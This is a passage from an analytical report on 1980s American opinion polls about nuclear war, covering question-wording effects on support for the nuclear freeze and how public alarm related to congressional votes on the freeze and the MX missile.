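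Ingram emphasises larger falls among supporters of the governing parties. Support for a nuclear strike fell from 24.6 to 15.8 percent among American Democrats and from 33.3 to 22.3 percent among British Conservatives. The number of Democrats in favour fell by 30, from 96 to 66, but the total for the whole American sample fell by only 27, so the number in favour among the other Americans in the sample rose slightly, from 62 to 65. Perhaps Democrats were more willing to believe the graphics, or were thinking about a decision that a Democratic president would have to make. But when a survey is divided into many groups, some will show large differences by chance.

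This is better evidence than any from the 1980s that a scientific warning can change opinions on nuclear policy. It also fits Nelson and Slem's explanation of why *The Day After* did not change opinions. The information was directly relevant to the question, because a country that starts a nuclear winter may starve its own people even if nobody fires back.

Campaigners can draw only limited conclusions from the experiment. Participants were asked about an imaginary crisis, and they answered within minutes, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted until the next day. The informed group had also just estimated deaths from starvation, which may have influenced them as much as the graphics did. Ingram did not ask whether people felt more worried or more helpless, or whether they would do anything. Even without the information, four in five people opposed a nuclear strike or were neutral.

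Later research does not fill these gaps. Kause and colleagues mapped 256 articles covering 309 studies and more than 640,000 participants, but only 22 percent of the articles used samples that represented the general population. Only four studies were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Only ten articles used a validated scale to measure action.

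Most psychological research on worry about nuclear war dates from around the end of the Cold War. In the past dozen years, political scientists have mainly studied when people would approve of using nuclear weapons, as Ingram did. Kause's team recommends finding out what people know, and need to know, about the environmental effects of nuclear weapons. Researchers have used this approach for health risks, terrorism and climate change, but not for nuclear weapons.

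## What Americans expected and feared from 1980 to 1989

Powell found that Americans' expectation of nuclear war peaked in 1982, the year before *The Day After* and the nuclear winter campaign. If he is right, the two best-publicised warnings of the decade came when that expectation was already falling. Polls that repeated the same question support a fall by the end of the decade, but they do not confirm a peak in 1982.

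### Why Powell's averages are weak evidence

Powell calculated the percentage of respondents to each of his 44 poll questions who called a nuclear war inevitable or at least somewhat likely, then averaged the percentages for each year. The average was 40.25 percent in 1982 and 22.5 percent in 1991. His thesis gives two figures for 1983, 38.86 and 38.36 percent, so the fall from 1982 was either 1.4 or 1.9 points.

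The mix of questions alone could produce a change that small. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 4 percent risk of nuclear war every year. For her, the chance of a war within T years is

1 − 0.96^T

or about 12 percent over three years, 34 percent over ten and 80 percent over forty. She would call nuclear war unlikely if asked about "the next few years", as ABC and the Washington Post put it in November 1983, but likely if asked about her lifetime. If pollsters asked more about the near future in one year than in the year before, Powell's average would fall without anyone changing their mind.

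Other details of wording can matter even more than the time limit. Mueller describes a Roper question from the mid-1940s that asked whether there would probably be another big war in the next 25 to 30 years, or whether there was "a fairly good chance to avoid it". Fewer people expected war when asked this way than when pollsters asked plainly about the next ten years. In the spring of 1976, interviewers asked half of a national sample whether the United States would fight in a "war" within ten years, and 57 percent said yes. They asked the other half about a "world war", and 43 percent said yes. Mueller concluded that such polls cannot show how many people really believed war was coming. They can show whether the number was rising or falling, as long as the wording stays the same.

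Powell's lowest average, 12.5 percent for 1986, can mislead because it combines answers to two different questions from a single February poll. One asked about the chance of nuclear war with the Soviet Union within 15 years, and the other asked about war with China. The Soviet figure alone could have been anywhere up to 25 percent. Powell treats the result as an anomaly.

Powell also misdates one of his examples, a Roper poll in which 43 percent thought a nuclear war with Russia was very or fairly likely in the next five to ten years. His text dates the interviews between 29 October and 5 November 1989, but his list of polls identifies the survey as Roper Reports 83-10, which places it in 1983. A figure that high would also be very surprising in the week before the Berlin Wall opened. The interviews therefore began the day before *Parade* published Sagan's article and ended two weeks before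 *The Day After*. Expectations were already high before the film, and this one poll was slightly above Powell's average for 1982.

### Questions that pollsters repeated

The table gives shortened versions of the main questions on likelihood and worry. Where a row has two dates, the pollster asked the same or nearly the same question twice.

| Question | Pollster | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
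| Will the United States fight in another world war within ten years? | National Opinion Research Center | Spring 1976 | 43% expected it |
| Is there a real chance of nuclear war somewhere in the world within five years? | *Time* | Late 1981 | 63% saw one |
| How likely is a nuclear war between the United States and Russia in the next five to ten years? | Roper | October–November 1983 | 43% said very or fairly likely |
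| What is the chance of a world war in the next ten years? | Gallup | End of 1983; 1989 | 52%, then 29%, put it at 50% or higher |
| How likely is a nuclear war? | University of Pittsburgh | 1978; May–June 1987 | 28.7%, then 39.1%, said likely or very likely |
| Do you frequently think and worry about the chances of nuclear war? | Gallup for *Newsweek* | Autumn 1981; March 1982 | 18%, then 19%, said they did |
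| How much do you worry about the possibility of nuclear war? | Yankelovich, Skelly & White | September 1983; November 1985 | 86%, then nearly 80%, said a lot or a little |

TIME's *America's Fretful Mood* has the highest figure for the likelihood of war, and it is the easiest to misread. People who saw "a real chance" of nuclear war somewhere in the world might have been thinking of a war between two countries other than the United States, and might still have considered it improbable.

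Gallup's 52 percent, cited in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, is much higher than Powell's average of about 39 percent for the same year, partly because it includes everyone who put the chance at exactly 50 percent. Some of them may have chosen that figure because they had no idea. Gallup also asked about a world war, which need not be nuclear. Fiske reports that in surveys since 1946, between 63 and 79 percent of Americans had believed that any major war would be nuclear. If the same share of the people who expected a world war in 1983 believed this, then between 33 and 41 percent of the public expected a nuclear war. This rough estimate is consistent with Powell's average.

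The declines were also similar in size. Gallup's figure fell by 44 percent of its starting value between 1983 and 1989, and Powell's average fell by 42 percent between 1983 and 1991. The two methods have different faults, but both indicate that far fewer Americans expected a war by the end of the decade. They do not show when the decline began, because no question about likelihood in this report was asked in both 1982 and 1983. Worry, the nearest substitute, was still rising in 1983.

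However, Nehnevajsa (1987), in *Some Issues in Emergency Management*, found that more Americans thought nuclear war likely than in his 1978 survey. The report drew on telephone interviews with 1,595 adults for the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which was responsible for civil defence. Expectations could have risen well above 39 percent between the two surveys and then partly fallen, but in mid-1987 Americans were evidently still more inclined to expect a nuclear war than before the invasion of Afghanistan.

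Nehnevajsa also calculated an index of how likely people thought nuclear war was. It stayed between 0.415 and 0.469 across six surveys in 24 years. This average can hold steady while more people answer "likely" if others become more confident there will be no war. Even so, the narrow range is a reason to be cautious about treating the early 1980s as a time of unique dread.

### Worry and expected survival

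The *Newsweek* and Yankelovich results can both be true because the polls asked about worry in different ways. Fewer than one in five people told *Newsweek*'s pollsters that they frequently thought and worried about nuclear war, but in September 1983 more than four in five told Yankelovich that they worried at least a little. Yankelovich's interviewers named the danger and asked people to rate it, and hardly anyone is completely indifferent to nuclear war when asked about it directly. The *Newsweek* question was closer to asking whether people thought about nuclear war on an ordinary day.

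*Newsweek*'s polls also included an answer choice that bears on psychic numbing. In the autumn of 1981, 47 percent said they were concerned about nuclear war but tried to put it out of their minds, and 49 percent said so the following March. Powell thinks they did this because they felt they could do little about it, but the question did not ask for reasons. The other choices were to worry frequently or to think war unlikely, so someone who was moderately concerned and busy with other things had no better choice. People who were numb in Lifton's sense would probably have chosen the same answer, so the poll cannot show how many there were.

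Lyons reports in *The Gallup Brain* that several months after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, 52 percent of Americans rated their chances of surviving an all-out nuclear war as poor and 37 percent as "just 50-50". By the early 1980s, according to Fiske, about 70 percent rated their chances as poor. *Newsweek*'s poll of March 1982 found a lower share, 51 percent, but it had asked about a limited war in which the Soviet Union attacked some American military bases. People in 1982 were thus about as pessimistic about surviving a limited attack as people in 1963 had been about surviving an all-out war.

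Most of this pessimism predated *The Day After*, and it was less complete than the film's critics feared. Nehnevajsa's respondents in 1987 expected about 27 percent of the population to survive a nuclear attack under existing conditions, yet 63 percent of respondents thought the nation could be rebuilt. The survey dealt mainly with civil defence, and its questions about shelters and evacuation may have encouraged people to think about recovery.

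Expectations about warning time changed more. In 1978, about 20 percent expected no warning before a nuclear war, and 21 percent expected more than three days. By 1987, 38 percent expected no warning and only 2 percent expected more than three days. People who expect no warning have less reason to trust evacuation plans, and perhaps less reason to think any preparation is worthwhile.

Nehnevajsa also asked about nuclear winter. Nearly four years after the *Parade* article, about four in ten people had heard of nuclear winter, but they knew little about it.

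### Nuclear war against the economy

Pollsters often asked people to name the most important problem facing the country. Powell compared the answers in 69 surveys from 1982 to 1994 and found that more people named the economy than nuclear war in every year. Even in the December 1983 poll in which 18 percent named nuclear war, 52 percent named an economic problem.

These answers measure salience and are a poor guide to fear. A woman who has just lost her job may be terrified of nuclear war and still say "unemployment". Because the question makes people choose among problems, nuclear war can also rise in the ranking when another problem becomes less pressing. This seems to have happened in 1985, the only year in which nuclear war came close to the economy in the ranking. Concern about the economy was unusually low that year, and the share of people who worried about nuclear war was slightly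 smaller than at the end of 1983, although the ranking alone would have suggested that nuclear fear was growing.

The format of a survey question can also affect the answers, a problem Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick took up in *The perceived threat of nuclear war, salience and open questions* (1986). An open question lets people name whatever comes to mind first, while a closed question gives them a list, and a list that includes nuclear war reminds them of it. Powell's 69 surveys used many labels for nuclear and economic concerns, from "arms control" to "high cost of living", so small differences between years in his data mean little.

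### Defence spending and arms talks

Support for higher defence spending changed far more than anything measured around *The Day After*. Smith, in *The Polls*, gives the results of a question that the National Opinion Research Center asked in the same form for years, about whether the country was spending too little, too much or the right amount on the military:

| Date | Too little | About right | Too much |
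|---|---|---|---|
| March 1973 | 11.9% | 47.8% | 40.3% |
| March 1978 | 29.2% | 47.1% | 23.6% |
| March 1980 | 60.2% | 27.5% | 12.3% |
| March 1982 | 30.9% | 37.6% | 31.6% |

The share who wanted more spending doubled in the two years that included the invasion of Afghanistan, and halved in the next two. With samples of about 1,500, chance cannot explain swings of this size. Smith attributes the fall to people having heard about the increases in the defence budget and no longer thinking the military badly short of money. After the elections of November 1982, TIME reported that the vast majority of Americans disagreed with Reagan's insistence that the build-up must not slow down. All this came before the warnings of late 1983 and shows that opinion on nuclear policy could change, so a lack of change after the film does not mean that people's views were fixed.

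Opinion on arms control was steadier. Large majorities supported it in principle throughout the period, but they did not support every treaty. When the superpowers signed SALT II, an agreement to limit long-range nuclear weapons, in June 1979, supporters outnumbered opponents among informed Americans. By early autumn, opponents outnumbered supporters. Smith attributes this change to opposition in the Senate and the discovery of a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba. He saw the same pattern in the response to the nuclear freeze, with people liking the goal but insisting that any reductions be fair and that each side be able to check on the other.

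Dislike of the Soviet Union did not reduce public support for diplomacy. Between 1974 and 1981, Americans' opinions of the Soviet Union became much worse, but the share who wanted the government to make a major effort to improve relations with Moscow rose from 33 to 46 percent. By 1984, according to *Public mood*, Americans no longer saw the Soviets in black-and-white terms and were ready for more far-reaching agreements. In Nehnevajsa's 1987 survey, an even-handed arms agreement was the most popular way to reduce the danger of war, while more than half of respondents rejected limits on American weapons alone.

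In *The Politics of Failure*, Graham (1989) reviewed more than 500 surveys from 1938 to 1988 and also found attitudes to arms control relatively stable. His most useful finding for judging the warnings is that public awareness, knowledge and interest were about twice as high for nuclear weapons as for the negotiations and agreements meant to control them. A film about the weapons' effects therefore covered the part of the subject people already knew best.

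### What moved expectations

Mueller's study of the years up to 1963 offers the best evidence on what makes people expect war. He compared polls with a daily score for how belligerent or conciliatory each side was. Hostile acts and statements tended to raise expectations of war, and friendly ones to lower them. Expectations rose after the communist coup in Czechoslovakia in 1948, at the start of the Korean War and during the Berlin crisis of 1961.

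In the autumn of 1979, 18 percent of Americans told Roper that Russia would risk a major war to achieve global domination. By February 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, 39 percent said so. Worry about nuclear war also rose after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983.

Events are hard to separate from media coverage, however. Mueller's scores came from the front page of the *New York Times*, with more weight for bigger headlines, so they measured how prominently one newspaper reported events. Graham likewise concluded that the public reacted to real events as the media reported them, rather than taking its opinions from political leaders and experts. Neither study shows how people would have reacted to the same events with half the coverage. But the autumn of 1983 gives some idea of how coverage affects opinion when the danger itself does not change. Television,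 magazines and newspapers were full of nuclear war. Powell found seven questions about its likelihood from that year, four of them asked in November or December, and saw no sign that people's answers changed.

The polling record also depends on how interested pollsters were in the subject. They almost stopped asking about world war after 1963, and had asked so little in 1962 that there are virtually no poll results on it from the Cuban missile crisis. A cluster of questions in late 1983 shows that the subject was in the news, but not that the public was more afraid.

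The freeze campaign is a weaker explanation for the rise. It grew quickly in 1982, the year Powell's figures peaked, and won votes in eight states that November. But *Time* had already found widespread expectation of nuclear war in late 1981, and most of the fall in support for defence spending came before the march in New York. Fear of war probably helped the campaign recruit. The campaign may then have kept the subject in people's minds, but no pollster here questioned people just before and just after its main events.

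The recession of the early 1980s might have made people gloomy about everything, including war, which could account for part of Powell's peak. It does not explain why worry about nuclear war increased in 1983 as the economy recovered, or why the *Los Angeles Times* found people more concerned about nuclear war and less about unemployment in January 1985. The economy better explains how often people named nuclear war as the country's main problem than how likely they thought it was.

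That leaves better relations with Moscow as the most likely cause of the decline. Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985 and signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in December 1987. If his arrival alone had reassured people, Nehnevajsa should have found less expectation of war in mid-1987. The treaty, and the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan that ended in February 1989, may have mattered more. Checking this would require Gallup's figures for each year between 1983 and 1989, because a steady fall from 1984 would suggest a different cause than a sudden fall after the treaty.

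## How question wording changed support for the nuclear freeze

In a New York Times/CBS poll from the spring of 1982, 72 percent of Americans supported freezing American and Soviet nuclear arsenals at their present levels. But only 30 percent said they would support a freeze that gave the Soviets an advantage in nuclear strength, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage*.

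One explanation for why *The Day After* did not raise support for the freeze is Fiske's ceiling effect, meaning that support was already too high to rise much. That explanation depends on how firmly this majority held its views. If most of these people had barely thought about the subject, the film's lack of effect is more surprising, because weak opinions should be easy to change.

### What the pollsters asked

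The campaign wanted a halt to testing, production and deployment that each side could verify, but pollsters shortened this in different ways. A freeze "at present levels" leaves out testing and inspection. Andrew Kohut, the president of the Gallup Organization, described his company's version as "a bilateral, verifiable freeze" in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* (1982), which aired on public television less than a week before that year's congressional elections.

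Politicians used the word "freeze" even more broadly. In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected an immediate negotiated freeze and endorsed one that would begin only after both countries had cut their forces sharply to equal levels (Congressional Research Service, 1982). John Rousselot, a California Republican, had voted for the delayed version, and a campaign group put him on its "Doomsday Dozen" list of congressmen to defeat. On the same programme as Kohut, he protested that he too favoured a freeze, provided that the two sides were equal and the United States could monitor the Soviets. Someone who told a pollster they supported "a freeze" could have meant the campaign's version or Rousselot's.

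Kohut said that Gallup had been asking about a freeze for 15 months, and that support had been close to 70 percent from the start and had hardly changed. But 61 percent would not favour a freeze if it meant that the Soviet Union kept a nuclear advantage, and 60 percent did not trust the Soviets to honour the agreement.

Support was lowest for a freeze by the United States alone. Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* reports that 22 percent of the public favoured a unilateral freeze in a May 1983 Gallup poll of 1,540 adults for the National Association of Evangelicals. About three-quarters doubted that the Soviets would allow inspection.

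| What the question proposed | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A freeze by both countries at present levels | New York Times/CBS, 1982 | 72% in favour |
| A freeze that gave the Soviets an advantage | New York Times/CBS, 1982 | 30% in favour |
| A mutual, verifiable freeze | Gallup, 1981–82 | Close to 70% in favour |
| A freeze that left the Soviets with an advantage | Gallup, 1982 | 61% not in favour |
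| A freeze by the United States alone | Gallup, 1983 | 22% in favour |

The last row hardly shows a wording effect, since a unilateral freeze is a different policy that most campaigners did not propose. The two New York Times/CBS figures are more revealing because the basic policy stays the same and only its supposed result changes. If everyone who would accept a Soviet advantage also supported an ordinary freeze, then 30 percent of the public supported a freeze even if it gave the Soviets an advantage, 42 percent supported one only if it did not, and 28 percent did not support one at all. On that assumption, nearly six in ten supporters backed a freeze only conditionally.

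### Three explanations for the drop

Perhaps many people had no real opinion on the freeze. Since the 1960s, political scientists had argued that people often answer survey questions more or less at random when they have never considered the subject. CBS News and The New York Times conducted their 1982 surveys by telephone, according to the archive record (*CBS News/New York Times National Surveys, 1982*), so people had only moments to think.

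Purely random answers cannot explain the 42-point drop, though, because people who answer at random are as likely to say yes to one question as to the other. Such people also could not have made up more than 56 percent of the sample, since half of them would not have said yes to the ordinary freeze, and only 28 percent of all respondents did not say yes to it.

A better version of this explanation is that people without opinions respond to the wording of the question. They approve of a "freeze" because it sounds prudent and reject a "Soviet advantage" because it sounds like losing, though they had no preference before the pollster called.

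People may also have had a real but conditional opinion. The 42 percent may have assumed that a mutual freeze would be roughly equal, and said no when the interviewer took that assumption away. Their opinion of an equal freeze would then have stayed the same.

Or they may have sincerely wanted a freeze but not considered that it might leave the Soviets ahead, and changed their minds when the question mentioned it. In that case, 72 percent was the level of support before most people had heard from the opponents, and support would fall once they had.

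A single poll cannot distinguish these three possibilities, because each predicts 72 percent support on one question and 30 percent on the other. Researchers would need to ask the same people the ordinary question twice, some months apart, and in between tell a random half of them that a freeze might preserve a Soviet lead.

| Explanation | People who heard nothing new | People who heard the objection |
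|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | Many change their answers, in both directions | Much the same, because the objection leaves no lasting trace |
| Conditional opinion | Few change | Few change, except those who come to believe that the Soviets really would be ahead |
| Open to counter-argument | Few change | Many move from support to opposition and stay there |

Gallup's steady 70 percent doesn't rule out the first explanation. If thousands of people toss coins in July and again the next October, about half will get heads each time, even though many individuals will get a different result the second time. Only a panel study, which interviews the same people more than once, can show whether individual supporters kept their position from one poll to the next.

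In a 1989 pilot survey for the National Election Studies, researchers gave some people bare questions and gave others versions that included the main arguments on each side. In *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, Zaller (1990) found that including the arguments reduced the number of people who said they had no opinion, but he had only modest evidence that it made answers more stable. Kinder and Nelson likewise found that the arguments helped people express an opinion, but that the opinions were generally no more stable or deeply rooted. These results suggest that a pollster who explains the freeze and its drawbacks will get more answers, but that many of them may come from people who had no view until they heard the explanation.

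### The dispute over the majority

J. Michael Hogan and Ted J. Smith examined the freeze polls in "Polling on the Issues", a 1991 article in *Public Opinion Quarterly*. Hogan also disputes the supposed mandate for a freeze in his later book, *The Nuclear Freeze Campaign*, where he describes a wide gap between the myth and the reality of public opinion. He treats the campaign as a success in the media but a failure as a policy initiative.

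Conservatives had made a similar argument at the time. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982), published the day after voters in several states approved the freeze, conceded that the idea had "struck a responsive chord" with much of the electorate. But it argued that for two decades the public had consistently opposed agreements that would leave the United States inferior or rely on Soviet good faith.

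This is a good reason not to treat the 72 percent as support for every kind of freeze, but it doesn't show that the public had no opinion. People who insist on equality and inspection for twenty years have a fairly definite view of arms control, even if it is less useful to campaigners than unconditional support.

Everett Ladd, a political scientist who studied polls, also stressed continuity. Fiske cites his 1982 article "The Freeze Framework" for the finding that support had held firm since 1945. Nobody was proposing this particular freeze in 1945, so the finding must refer to support for mutual limits more generally. If the freeze resembled something people had favoured for years, they could support it without studying it, which would explain why it was popular as soon as Gallup asked about it.

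Fiske, citing Michael Milburn, Paul Watanabe and Bernard Kramer, reported that support for the freeze varied little between social groups. Campaigners could reasonably see this breadth as a national consensus, but people may also have been agreeing with a pleasant-sounding idea that nobody had yet attacked. A policy usually divides the public once people start arguing about it. Fiske reported that the groups did differ on questions about using nuclear weapons, with men and older people more willing to approve of their use.

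The strongest evidence that opinion was real but conditional is that people supported arms control while deeply distrusting the Soviet Union. Both attitudes appear in a digest of polls prepared for the White House, apparently from late 1981 and now in the Reagan Library. In one poll, 75 percent said they would approve if Reagan proposed that both countries cut their nuclear weapons by half, and 19 percent said they would disapprove. In the same group of questions, 84 percent said the Soviet Union was not doing all it could to keep the peace. Because 75 and 84 add up to 159, at least 59 percent of the sample must have given both answers, so most people clearly supported arms control without forgetting that it involved a country they distrusted.

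Someone who doesn't know how many warheads each side has can still tell an equal agreement from an unequal one. Graham found that Americans had extremely little detailed knowledge of nuclear issues but could still make quite subtle distinctions about foreign policy. In a separate collection of polls on missile defence, he found that answers were very sensitive to wording because people responded to the specific question they were asked.

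On several key questions in the 1983 Gallup poll, between a quarter and a third of evangelicals said they had no opinion, about ten percentage points more than the public at large. That implies a moderate share of the public, roughly 15 to 23 percent, had no opinion. These people were not counted as freeze supporters. It is uncertain how many others had no view but answered anyway.

In 1984 the Public Agenda Foundation, a research group in New York, and the Center for Foreign Policy Development at Brown University analysed public opinion and set out the choices for voters in a briefing book, "Voter Options on Nuclear Arms Policy". The Christian Science Monitor describes the book in *Framing the debate on nuclear weapons*. Asking people to compare several policies makes it harder for them to approve of a freeze merely because it sounds better than nothing.

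Daniel Yankelovich and John Doble drew on this work in their *Foreign Affairs* article *Public mood*. They found that most Americans opposed communism but did not want to be assertive in dealing with the Soviets, and that people's views of the Soviet Union were both positive and negative. They called these opinions contradictory, but the opinions are less so if read as two separate judgments, that the Soviet government was bad and that fighting it would be worse. A question about Soviet superiority brings out the first judgment, and one about a mutual freeze brings out the second.

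Entman and Rojecki (1993), in *Freezing out the public*, defended the majority most strongly, describing it as stable and "perhaps deeply felt". They argued that the news media had helped keep the public quiet while the government pursued the opposite policy. The polls are better evidence that support was stable than that it was deeply felt. John Isaacs, who worked to defeat opponents of the freeze, told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that perhaps 2 to 5 percent of people would base their vote on the issue. Isaacs had reason to estimate high, yet even his figure is a small share of the 70 percent majority.

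The conditional explanation fits this evidence best. Most people wanted a freeze that inspectors could verify, but about three-quarters doubted that the Soviets would allow inspection. Many supporters therefore favoured an agreement on terms they expected Moscow to refuse. This was awkward for campaigners, because these supporters could sincerely want a freeze without being angry with Reagan when he did not deliver it.

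### The ballot measures of November 1982

On 2 November 1982, nine states, the District of Columbia and more than 30 cities and counties voted on the freeze. About a quarter of the country's voters could take part. The votes were advisory, but they provided a test of the polls that another poll could not, because people had heard weeks of argument before voting.

The idea of using the ballot came from Massachusetts. A local organiser recalls in WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level* that activists in the west of the state gathered signatures to put an advisory question before voters, and found it "a marvelous tool for educating people". They held house meetings and rallies and bought television spots. By March 1982, before the November state votes on the freeze, more than a million people had endorsed a halt through local and state referendums, according to the Congressional Research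 Service's *Nuclear Weapons Freeze Movement* (1982).

NZPA-Reuter's *U.N. backs N-arms freeze* reported that voters in eight of the nine states and in the District of Columbia approved the freeze. Arizona rejected it. About 60 percent of voters across all the measures were in favour, compared with only about 52 percent on California's Proposition 12.

Reagan said in October that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating honest supporters of the freeze. A 25-minute film opposing the freeze, featuring the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, was due to air in 40 states. Supporters in California answered the main objection in a commercial for Proposition 12, in which the actor Judd Hirsch promised "No trusting; no guesswork" and said there would be no deal without a way to check on the Russians.

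A rough calculation shows what the result implies if support was conditional. Suppose that the voters resembled the New York Times/CBS sample, and that a share *q* of the 42 percent who attached a condition came to believe that the Soviets would have an advantage. Support would then be

support = 72 − 42 × q

A vote of 60 percent gives a *q* of about 0.29, and California's 52 percent gives about 0.48. If the opponents had convinced everyone that a freeze would leave the Soviets ahead, the measures would have received 30 percent and lost almost everywhere. The opponents evidently convinced some conditional supporters, perhaps nearly half of them in California, but not most of them nationally.

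The calculation is only a guide, because midterm voters are not a random sample of the public and campaigners could choose states where they expected to do well. Some people may also have voted against the freeze for reasons unrelated to Soviet strength. Even so, support ended up about ten points below its level in the polls, which suggests that objections could persuade some supporters but would not easily eliminate the majority.

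A poll for TIME after the elections found other signs that the administration's arguments had an effect. Thirty-nine percent agreed with Reagan's claim that foreign communists had "duped" the movement's leaders, although the magazine called the claim totally unsupported. Only 32 percent saw the freeze as a grass-roots movement, down from 38 percent in June. The share who thought the defence budget could be cut without endangering the country fell from 66 percent in October to 56 percent. But Reagan had damaged the movement's reputation more than he had won people over to his own policy. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *1982 Chicago Council Survey*, conducted in November and December, still found important differences between the public and the administration on arms control and defence spending.

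The votes are also weak evidence of how much people cared, since marking an advisory question takes a few seconds. In a *Newsweek* poll that October, 61 percent said they would be more likely to vote against a candidate who opposed a verifiable freeze. Californians had that choice in the Senate race between Jerry Brown, the Democrat, who supported the freeze, and Pete Wilson, who opposed it. They approved Proposition 12 and elected Wilson. Voters had many other reasons to choose between the two men, and Kohut said that the economy far overshadowed the freeze in the national campaign.

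### Whether fear produced the support

Brown had appealed to fear in one of his commercials. Celebrities and ordinary people said what they wanted to go on doing, from making music to playing baseball, and a child said, "I want to go on living." An announcer then told viewers to vote for their lives. The commercial was so controversial that the campaign withdrew it after a week. The Proposition 12 commercials spent more time on inspection and on the argument that both sides already had enough bombs. The Proposition 12 campaigners had noticed which doubts people expressed in polls. But nobody tested the two approaches against each other, and Brown's defeat is weak evidence about the effect of his commercial.

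The most heavily publicised warnings came too late to have created majority support for the freeze. Gallup was finding support close to 70 percent from the summer of 1981, and the state votes took place in November 1982, about a year before Sagan's *Parade* article and *The Day After* appeared. The 77 percent in Fiske's review is somewhat higher than Gallup's earlier figure, but differences in question wording could easily explain that.

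Mohr wrote in 1985 that *The Day After*, *Threads* and similar films had made North Americans more supportive of disarmament. His only evidence was one Canadian poll from August 1984, which cannot show an increase. In the United States, a large majority was already in favor before any of these films came out.

Earlier warnings, such as Caldicott's speeches, could still have contributed to support for the freeze. But if Ladd was right that the public had supported mutual limits since 1945, that support had lasted through calm periods as well as frightening ones.

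Supporters of the freeze also differed from opponents in more than their level of fear. White (1986) reported three studies of Americans' views on disarmament and a freeze. In the first, people who did not support a freeze were considerably more hostile to the Soviet Union and more willing to defer to experts. In another, people who placed a high value on children were more likely to favour disarmament. The third, in Muncie, Indiana, found that fear and distrust of the Soviet Union was one of two basic factors separating supporters from opponents.

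Fear could thus raise or lower support for a freeze, depending on what people were afraid of. People who mainly feared the weapons had a reason to want both sides to stop building them, while those who mainly feared the Soviets had a reason to want more missiles. A film about an attack on Kansas could frighten both groups.

Women reported more anxiety about nuclear war than men in several studies, but Milburn's team found little difference in their support for the freeze. This also suggests that anxiety was not the main source of support. Fiske suggests that men may have been less willing to admit to being afraid, in which case the real gap in fear was smaller than it looked. Overall support was also so high that it left little room for women to be far ahead. But women were less likely than men to approve of using force, typically by 5 to 10 points, so their similar support for the freeze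 suggests that men and women may have reached it for somewhat different reasons.

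## Whether public alarm changed arms policy

About seven in ten Americans supported a nuclear freeze in 1982 and 1983, but their government never negotiated one. American policy did change. By January 1984 Ronald Reagan was calling for cooperation with Moscow, and in December 1987 he signed the INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Some historians credit the protesters with this change. Others credit the television film *The Day After*, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev or a plan Reagan had all along.

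Warnings about nuclear war could have influenced policy in two ways. They could have worried citizens, who then put pressure on Congress and the White House by voting, marching and lobbying. Or they could have frightened the leaders themselves, without any change in public opinion. The surveys that found no shift in policy views after *The Day After* therefore don't rule out that the film affected policy.

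Any claim that public alarm changed arms policy has to pass three tests. The policy must have changed after the alarm. Documents from the time, or at least officials' later accounts, should show that policymakers acted because of it. It must also be likely that they would have acted differently without it, which always involves some guesswork.

### Congress and the freeze

*Calling to Halt* estimates that about three-quarters of a million people marched to Central Park in New York on 12 June 1982. The historian Lawrence Wittner writes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that the freeze campaign delivered petitions with more than 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions to the United Nations.

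Less than eight weeks later, the House of Representatives chose the Reagan-backed alternative to an immediate freeze. Reagan had telephoned members himself. "We've just won it 204 to 202," Reagan (1982) wrote in his diary. If one supporter had switched sides, the alternative would have failed on a tie.

The totals below come from Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1983) and its pages on the votes of August 1982, 31 October 1983 and 7 November 1983.

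| Date | Chamber | Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 1982 | House | Replace the freeze resolution with a call for equal and sharply reduced forces | 204 | 202 |
| 4 May 1983 | House | Pass an amended freeze resolution | 278 | 149 |
| 31 October 1983 | Senate | Set aside Edward Kennedy's freeze amendment | 58 | 40 |
| 7 November 1983 | Senate | Delete money for the MX missile | 37 | 56 |

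The freeze side gained 76 votes in the House between August 1982 and May 1983. The Democrats' gain of about 26 seats in the November elections explains part of the increase, but the resolution had also become much easier to support. It grew from 16 lines to 152 as members added conditions, according to the peace researcher David Cortright, who directed the disarmament group SANE during the 1980s. The final version allowed the United States to keep modernising its weapons until both countries had ratified an agreement, and under a freeze each side could still replace old weapons one for one. Leon Panetta, a California Democrat, told the House that hawks and doves alike could "interpret anything you want in this resolution".

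Mackay reported in *The nuclear freeze resolution* that the debate lasted 42 hours over six days and that both sides agreed the resolution was mainly symbolic. Republicans had added a clause that would cancel the freeze if weapons reductions did not follow within a reasonable time. Their leader, Bob Michel, claimed that "the pure 'freeze' has lost". According to The Press, Reagan called the amended version greatly improved but still not something he could "responsibly support".

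All four votes took place before ABC broadcast *The Day After*, so the film cannot have influenced them. The Senate set Kennedy's amendment aside on the day Carl Sagan presented nuclear winter in Washington.

Congress had more effect on the MX, a new missile that carried ten warheads. In December 1982 it held up the money to start production. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credited the freeze movement with stimulating this rebellion and wrote that no modern president had previously lost a vote on a major weapons appropriation. By 1985, after years of lobbying by SANE and other groups, Congress had limited the programme to 50 missiles instead of the 200 first planned, a reduction of 1,500 warheads.

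Fear of nuclear war was only one reason for the opposition to the MX. The original plan would have moved the missiles across 25,000 square miles of Utah and Nevada, and ranchers, environmentalists, Native American communities and the Mormon church all objected. After the MX was defeated in late 1982, Al Gore, William Cohen and others in Congress offered to vote for it if the White House took arms talks more seriously. Cortright, who thought this bizarre, says they "traded the MX for arms control". By his account, the bargain forced the administration to adopt a more flexible negotiating position by late 1983. Pressure from disarmament groups thus helped produce a better offer to Moscow, but also, for a time, more votes for the MX, which those groups opposed.

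### The case for protest

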